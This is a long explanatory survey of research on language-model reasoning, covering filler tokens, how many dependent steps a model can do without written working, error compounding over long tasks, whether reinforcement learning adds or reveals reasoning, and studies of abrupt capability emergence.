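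Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that filler produced gains of up to 13 points, though the gains varied erratically. With Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds of filler helped with counting the variables in a piece of code, only some helped with multiplication, and none helped with multistep arithmetic. The kinds that hurt most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. On multiplication without examples, the gain remained even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from accessing the question, so it can't have come from work done on that particular problem at those positions.

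Small models also gain from filler on tests that need little calculation. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports improvements of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC from spaces, full stops and line breaks. These characters may just make the prompt easier for a model to handle, so a gain from filler doesn't show hidden reasoning without evidence like Brauer and colleagues' decoded sums. Baherwani and colleagues found that written steps still did better than filler.

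### One long chain or many short ones

A model can also use more computation without building on earlier results by sampling many short answers and taking a vote. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) devised problems on which this works very badly. One problem uses a network of two separate paths. Given one end of a path, the model must say which of two other endpoints it connects to.

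Suppose each path has length ten and the model can look up the neighbours of one point per written step. Nine look-ups are always enough to answer the question. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that with four or fewer, the chance of a correct answer is exactly one half. Voting over a thousand such chains does not help, because each chain is as likely to be wrong as right. Mirtaheri and colleagues also designed networks with many forks, where the number of short chains needed to match one long chain grows exponentially with the number of forks.

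The proofs assume one look-up per step, which simplifies how a transformer works. In experiments with a small transformer and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, slightly shortening the chain could require many more chains to make up for it. The problems were chosen to produce this effect. Voting or repeated sampling can do much better on tasks where a short attempt has a real chance of success, such as recalling a fact.

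### What one pass can do, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4

Models have become much better since 2020 at answering directly, without written steps. GPT-3 got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right after 50 solved examples. Baherwani and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B gets 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right after ten examples, without writing any working. But the same model scores close to zero on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations.

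Word problems show a smaller improvement. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% on GSM8K without steps in 2022. Kurtulush measured 39.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, although its score dropped to 30.4% when the names and numbers in the problems changed. Qwen2.5-32B has about one-seventeenth as many parameters as PaLM, so better training must account for much of this progress.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many dependent steps a model can complete in one pass. Its puzzle has several branches of equal length extending from a centre. The model receives all the links and the endpoint of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. Nothing near the centre identifies the right branch, so the model has to trace every link between the two points. Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to handle a given length if it did detectably better than guessing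 with at least one number of branches.

| Model | Longest branch without written steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters, trained on the puzzle | 3 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Progress was slow given the very large increase in model size. Without solved examples, GPT-5.4 handled a length of five, only one more than GPT-4o. Larger models handled extra branches much better than longer ones.

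The models' difficulty seems to lie in learning the method, not in carrying it out. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned language models only on branches of length six, seven or eight, none beat guessing, but some models fine-tuned on length five could then handle lengths up to eight. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps in one pass when their training mixed short and long problems. Models that could write out the path learned to solve 20-step puzzles within 20 training updates.

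Some planning improves with size alone. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose steadily through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion. The smaller models often identified what should come next without matching the earlier word to it. In a similar task, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

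The choice between "a" and "an" is a single token, so it doesn't depend on feeding outputs back into generation. Hanna and Ameisen found internal features for the planned word even in models that chose wrongly, and strengthening those features made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models choose "an" more often. So this ability too was partly present before it was visible in the scores. Planning further ahead remained rare. The larger models could complete a rhyming couplet more than half the time, but they seldom shaped the line in advance to fit the rhyme.

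### How far a model gets before it fails

The product behind exact-match scores, *p*^*L*, also limits how long a model can run. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the model never corrects a mistake, the length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s* is

H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of one half, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps before success falls to 50% |
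|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, but makes the tasks it can complete ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. By the formula, the error rate per step only has to halve over the same period to produce that doubling.

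To see whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to the running total and reply with the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

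At a constant accuracy of 99%, the model would have reached 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way. Long inputs were one cause. To look for another, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. They marked a turn as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. This resembles Janus's point about stories, that a model continues the kind of text it has been given.

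Larger models lasted for more turns, and voting among several outputs did not give the same improvement. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, but even these models got worse when the history contained errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or working out each turn afresh, without their earlier reasoning in the input, may have protected them. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers removed old turns from the context, which supports the second explanation. On this task, feeding back less of the model's own output helped, as long as the latest total stayed in the context.

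Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up within one turn with at least 80% success. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six when they answered directly. The reasoning models of 2025 did far better. The last column applies the formula to their results:

| Model, with written reasoning | Words added in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
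| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

An eighteenfold difference in length therefore corresponds to accuracies of about 99.8% and 99.99% per step. The same reasoning may explain some failures on the hardest puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models in that paper followed the right method for many steps before going wrong.

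### Separating the effect of size from the effect of steps

Kurtulush's two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, make it possible to compare the two causes on the same tests:

| Test | Points gained from the larger model, answering directly | Points gained from written steps, in the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.8 | 68.0 |
| MATH | 15.1 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 4.0 | 0.0 |

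Judging by the data, the ability to answer factual multiple-choice questions came mainly with scale, as did short-range planning, such as choosing "an" before "accountant". Scale here has to include the amount and quality of training. Recalling obscure facts can depend on both scale and written steps, because training puts the facts in the weights but some models can retrieve them only after writing down related facts.

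Models need to write out their working for calculations with many dependent steps, though the number of steps they can do without it keeps rising. Four-digit multiplication once seemed to require written working, but a large model can now do it without any. It therefore makes more sense to say that long calculations need written working than to say that arithmetic does.

Long tasks need both written steps and high accuracy at each step. Better training can provide much of that accuracy without more parameters. In Kurtulush's tests, writing out steps raises Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by about 60 points, even though the model is far smaller than the threshold reported in 2022 for chain of thought to help.

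The ability to write programs may still have a threshold of this kind. On HumanEval, explaining the solution first lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 28.7 points and raised Qwen2.5-32B's by 23.2. Kurtulush treats the smaller model's loss as unexplained. The comparison is also less clean than the others because a program is long enough to contain intermediate steps of its own.

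## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning or reveals it, 2024 to 2026

Reasoning models write long solutions because of reinforcement learning. Since OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this training teaches a model new ways of reasoning or makes it rely on ones it already had but seldom used.

### Rewarding correct answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training in detail. DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for any one token. To make a version called R1-Zero, the company used reinforcement learning alone, without showing the model any worked solutions. Each training step went as follows:

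1. Give the model 32 questions with checkable answers, in a template that asks for reasoning first and an answer second.
2. Sample 16 answers to each question.
3. Have a program reward each answer for being correct and for following the template. The content of the reasoning earns nothing.
4. Compare each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question: *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
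5. Adjust the weights so that answers with a positive *A* become more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each correct answer then gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's *A*, even tokens in useless steps. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has only a 0.16% chance of producing a correct answer among 16. The method can therefore reinforce only what the model already produces occasionally.

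### What DeepSeek reported, and what base models already did

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its score on the hardest level of the MATH test rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work, reconsidered steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek highlighted one answer in which the model broke off from an equation to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

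The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a distinct change in how the model reasons. But at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point. The new limit may explain part of the increase in "wait", since longer answers give the model more room to reconsider.

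DeepSeek says that the base model's training text included a good deal of written reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

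*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies that traced reflection back to the base model, and gives an example from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Given an AIME problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items, the model calculated a negative number, wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its second attempt ended in 900 = 1,924, so it abandoned that too. Its third attempt gave the correct answer, 73.

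This solution shows that a model can notice a mistake and try again without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues picked it by hand from 2,048 samples, so it doesn't show how often the model behaves this way.

### Counting problems solved in many attempts

A score of 15.6% on single attempts could mean that a model solves 15.6% of the problems every time, or that it solves every problem 15.6% of the time. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, can tell these apart. Researchers usually draw *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

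pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the chance that a random three include a correct one is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Two studies from 2024 showed that models could solve many more problems when sampled repeatedly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open DeepSeek model repair faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Chen Li and colleagues tested a fine-tuned LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. Its first answer was right 49.5% of the time, but at least one of 256 answers was right for 97.7% of the problems. As with PassUntil, every attempt started again from the same prompt.

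Pass@k can also reverse a comparison between two models. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it might solve six of them 90% of the time and the other four never.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | 100% | 60% |

Someone who uses the model once per problem will much prefer the trained version, although the base model can solve more of the problems.

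### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

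Testing fewer attempts can give the opposite impression. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their base versions and presents this as a sign of new reasoning patterns, but it tested only up to 16 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed a training run of their own, in which Qwen2.5-7B practised on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 others from the same set and on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems:

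| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in the single-attempt score came in the first 150 training steps, during which the 256-attempt score fell almost not at all. Over the next 300 steps, the single-attempt score rose by about 3 points while the 256-attempt score fell by more than 4.

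Yue and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve is too broad. They tested six algorithms, and with 256 attempts per problem, all six scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500. Three also scored a fraction of a point higher on Omni-MATH. These results better support a weaker claim, that training greatly improved the first attempt but added almost nothing to what the model could solve in 256 attempts.

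The lists of individual problems solved support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. For one part of a programming test, the lists contain 23 problems for the starting model and 20 for the trained one, and only one of those 20 was not on the starting model's list.

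Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's written solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So when training widens the range of problems a model can solve, pass@k can show it. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning didn't widen the range because a model can be rewarded only for solutions it samples, and its existing tendencies determine which those are.

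Yue and colleagues used short training runs, however, and leave open whether more training would eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a far larger model, for more than twenty times as many steps.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A model's guesses aren't uniformly random, but a high pass@1024 on such a test is not enough to show that it can reach the answers by reasoning.

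Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without any working.

| Test | Model | Rarely solved problems checked | With at least one valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 6 (a seventh was unclear) | 5 |
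| AIME 2024 | Trained | 6 | 4 |

By these figures, few of the successes were lucky, and the base model's share of lucky successes was no higher than the trained model's. But the AIME sample is tiny, and reading solutions is an imperfect check. The solution about the 900 residents, which the paper presents as correct, contains two errors. Its formula is right, but the model gave the sum of the four ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the sum of 437 and 468 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right. This may have been luck, or the model may have remembered the answer, because the exam took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5.

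Programming tests answer the objection better, since a program that passes a whole set of tests is unlikely to be a guess. The base models caught up on these tests too as the number of attempts grew.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. They found low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own more typical answers, and interpret this to mean that the base model could already produce these solutions. They used only two AIME problems, and perplexity is an average over all the tokens. If a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive step to which the base model assigns a probability of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. A solution with low perplexity could therefore still depend on a step that the base model would almost never generate.

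### Matching reinforcement learning without training

If training only makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, October 2025) tested this with a procedure that uses no training or answer key. The procedure aims to sample complete texts in proportion to *p*⁴, where *p* is the probability the base model assigns to the text. This strongly favours the most probable texts.

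Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a solution with "Factor" 40% of the time, which leads to a single solution, and with "Expand" 60% of the time, which leads to two solutions with a probability of 30% each. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power gives 0.0256 for the first and 0.0081 for each of the others, so the sampled solution begins with "Factor" 61% of the time. At the equivalent low temperature, the first token is weighted by 0.4⁴ for "Factor" and 0.6⁴ for "Expand", so the solution begins with "Expand" 84% of the time, even though both solutions that begin that way are less probable than the one that begins with "Factor".

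Nobody can calculate *p*⁴ for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953:

1. Have the base model write the next 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Choose a random position anywhere in the text so far, keep what comes before it, and have the model rewrite the rest.
3. Accept the rewrite with probability min(1, [*p*(new)⁴ × *q*(old)] / [*p*(old)⁴ × *q*(new)]). Here *q*(new) is the chance that step 2 turns the old text into the new one, and *q*(old) is the chance of the reverse. Otherwise keep the old text.
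4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1, until the answer is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

In step 3, for example, suppose the model writes its rewrites at the ordinary temperature and one is half as probable as the old text. The first ratio is then 1/16 and the second is 2, so the rewrite has a one in eight chance of replacing the old text. A rewrite more probable than the old text always replaces it.

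Karan and Du compared the procedure with reinforcement learning on MATH training problems. Besides MATH500, they used HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions):

| Model | Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
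| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on MATH500 and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. It also kept the variety that training tends to remove, so it did as well as the base model when given many attempts. It uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

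Low temperature alone provided most of the improvement on MATH500 for all three models. The large advantage over reinforcement learning with Phi is weak evidence, because training made that model worse at programming. Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. Qwen2.5-7B started at 49.8% on MATH500 here and at 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests, with the same weights.

These results are strong evidence that the Qwen models already had the ability to solve MATH problems, since a procedure that used no outside information brought out most of it. The results are inconclusive for harder problems. Power sampling makes the model's most probable outputs even more probable, so if the right solution is one in a million and several wrong ones are common, it makes the right one even rarer. Reinforcement learning can pick out a rare correct solution, provided the model ever samples it, because the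 reward adds information the model doesn't have.

In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) found another way to get some of the effect without training the model itself. They measured how reinforcement learning had changed the token scores of a 7-billion-parameter vision model and added that change to the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model. The large model's result on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, rose from 38.4% to 40.8%. The small trained model scored only 25.3%, so the large model probably gained a habit of checking from it rather than the answers. The gain was small, and with two other trained models it was under one point.

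### Training on problems the base model cannot solve

Evidence that reinforcement learning adds reasoning comes from longer training and from problems that combine several skills. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it learned to solve some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not an ordinary base model.

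Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a cleaner test using invented functions that transform strings of letters, so they knew what the model had seen. The model first learned what each function did, then practised combinations through reinforcement learning. It could then solve combinations it had never met, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a second kind of task on which it had practised no combinations, as long as it already knew the single steps. Yuan and colleagues found neither effect when they trained the model on the same data to predict the next token.

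Later experiments gave conflicting results about how much a model needs to know before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, using each result in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first seen solved examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

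*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports something similar for strings that pass through four functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Training first on combined examples brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%, with half as many training tokens in total. Here reinforcement learning extended an ability that came mostly from the examples.

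Practising skills separately seems to help much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. They often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practising single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although practising the combined tasks improves the single skills.

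Some results that look like new abilities are harder to interpret. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into pairs for training and tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. The gain is large, but the model trained on single problems could already solve many of the chains.

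Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of solutions instead of the score. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and could build expressions with shapes that training had not included. They learned balanced expressions, which split the work evenly, before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble with expressions nested on the right. Pass@k would miss these differences because it only counts whether an answer is correct.

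A model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by giving the model a little help from a teacher on a small number of such problems, until it sometimes succeeds. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning. But the teacher's help is outside information, so part of the new ability may come from the teacher, as in distillation.

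### What would count as a new ability

Under the strict definition in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), training expands a model's abilities if the trained model solves at least one problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. If both models can solve a problem and the trained one does so more often, training has only made the model more efficient.

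Taken literally, this definition rules out almost everything, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, and would eventually write any solution of finite length. Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. A usable definition therefore has to state a number of attempts.

Whether reinforcement learning appears to add an ability can depend on the measure used. Suppose a problem takes six steps, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 0.03%. It solves two-step problems once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to earn rewards. If training on those problems raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it will solve the six-step problem 53% of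 the time. Pass@256 would show this as a new ability, although the base model could already do each step some of the time.

Differences in the problems tested may explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the base model could solve within a few hundred attempts, where training had little left to add. Yuan and colleagues tested combinations of steps too long for the base model to solve in practice. Both results can be right, and reinforcement learning may work by making existing steps reliable enough to combine.

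A convincing case for a new ability would therefore require the base model to fail at pass@256, and to keep failing with better prompts, a lower temperature and power sampling. The trained model's reasoning should be valid as well as its answer, and its improvement should come from the reward, not from a teacher's solutions. The test problems should use combinations that appear in no stage of training, as in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which repeats Yuan and colleagues' string tasks under that condition. By these standards, the string experiments are the best evidence for new abilities, though the 2026 results suggest that reinforcement learning often needs some examples of combination to start from.

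Base models have also changed. Yandex trained *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) with a separate reasoning stage before releasing it as a base model. It solves 96.7% of the AIME 2026 problems within 32 attempts. If reinforcement learning on such a model mainly improves its first attempt, that will not show that reasoning comes from predicting ordinary text, because the model was already trained on text chosen to teach reasoning.

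## Whether the jumps are real inside the network, 2022 to 2026

A sudden rise in a test score may mean that the network changed suddenly, or only that the test missed earlier progress. To find out which, researchers have tracked the parts of a network as it trains, and have trained the same model many times to see whether the jump always comes at the same point. Nearly all these experiments measure the probability a model gives to text it didn't generate, so the jumps they find can't come from feeding the model's outputs back into generation.

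### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head gives weights to that position and the earlier ones, and draws information from them in proportion. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced one ability to pairs of such heads. Suppose a story has already mentioned "The Dursleys", which the model reads as "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", and the text has now reached "The Durs" again. The pair completes the name in two steps:

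1. A head in an earlier layer has marked every position with the token that came before it, so "leys" carries the mark "urs".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, starts from the current "urs", looks for a position marked "urs", finds "leys" and makes "leys" more probable as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together, but it can also make predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models predicted "Potter" there less well after induction heads formed than before.

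Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. For a model trained on as much text as GPT-3, the change would end within the first 2% of training.

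Models with more than one layer made the change at about the same time and ended at about 0.4 nats, whatever their size. One-layer models never made the change, because the second step needs the result of the first and a single layer can't do both. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token directly, one-layer models made the change too, and deeper models made it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

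This is good causal evidence for small models. For large ones, Olsson and colleagues could show only that the two changes coincided, sometimes using just 15 saved copies of a model. They point out that some other change, such as the model learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both.

Part of the mechanism forms before the ability appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked attention heads in Pythia, a family of open models with many saved copies from training. After 1.07 billion tokens, the scores of heads that mark the previous token were already about ten times their starting level, but the models were still almost no better at repeating random sequences. By the next stage examined, both the induction heads' scores and the models' ability to repeat sequences had risen sharply. The order was the same in two generations of OLMo, another open family. *Understanding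 AI from the Inside* says more generally that a behaviour can appear suddenly even if its mechanism developed gradually.

More complicated abilities may take several such changes. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained a model on the harder problem of inferring from examples which task to perform, and found that it learned in several phases, each with its own circuit.

### Smooth loss as a sum of jumps

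A network's overall loss falls smoothly, which needs explaining if networks learn in jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law, with the *k*th most common skill needed in proportion to *k*^−(*α*+1). Once the model has learned *n* skills, the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to *n*^−*α*.

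For example, let *α* be 1, so that predicting a token requires skill *k* with probability 0.61/*k*². Suppose the loss on a token is 1 if the model lacks the required skill and 0 if it has it.

| Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

From 10 skills onwards, every tenfold increase in skills cuts the loss to about a tenth, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average by only 1%, but on the tokens that need that skill the loss drops from 1 to 0 at once. (Real curves are much flatter. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083.)

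Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this structure, using 500 small tasks of very unequal frequency, and networks trained on it behaved as predicted. On real text, the loss of the Pythia models dropped at one particular size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. They can explain this if most tokens need several skills, though they admit that it might be simpler to suppose that the underlying learning is smooth. They also had only one training run for each size, so a sharp drop between two sizes could have been noise.

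*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the idea, to derive a scaling law for models that run short of new text. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) keeps the separate skills and their power law, but its mathematics suggests that a network learns many of them gradually and in parallel, rather than one after another. Both versions predict the same smooth loss, so the loss curve can't show which is right.

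In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for jumps in learning that the overall loss curve hides. They trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each digit of the answers. Grouping the digits by the shape of their loss curves separated hundreds from tens and units, but did not pick out the digits that involved a carry. They then split each change in loss into contributions from different directions in which the weights had moved, and grouped the digits again for each direction. In one of the new groups, 97% of the digits involved a carry, compared with at most 51% in any of the earlier groups. About a third of the new groups showed a sudden change after the ordinary loss curve had flattened. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar groups for points of grammar.

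The method shows that carrying has its own learning curve, which the average hides. It is weaker evidence that the model suddenly became able to carry, because a sharp improvement along one direction can coincide with declines along others. Kangaslahti and colleagues also left out directions and digits where the loss got worse.

### Training the same model 200 times

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao and colleagues supplied the repeated runs that Michaud and colleagues had lacked. They trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, and had markers to help them line up the digits. For each model size, the researchers trained 200 models that differed only in the seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and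 the order of the data.

At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, models that could handle the longer sums and models that mostly failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually, as did the average score over all runs.

A series with one run per size hides this. Suppose that 10% of small models, 40% of medium ones and 90% of large ones learn a task, and that a model scores 80% if it learns the task and 0% if it doesn't. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see one of the following:

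| Small | Medium | Large | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 48.6% |
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 32.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Any pattern in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one | | | 10.0% |

Four times out of five, the ability seems to appear abruptly at a particular size, and two researchers can easily disagree about which size. With enough runs, both would find averages of 8%, 32% and 72%.

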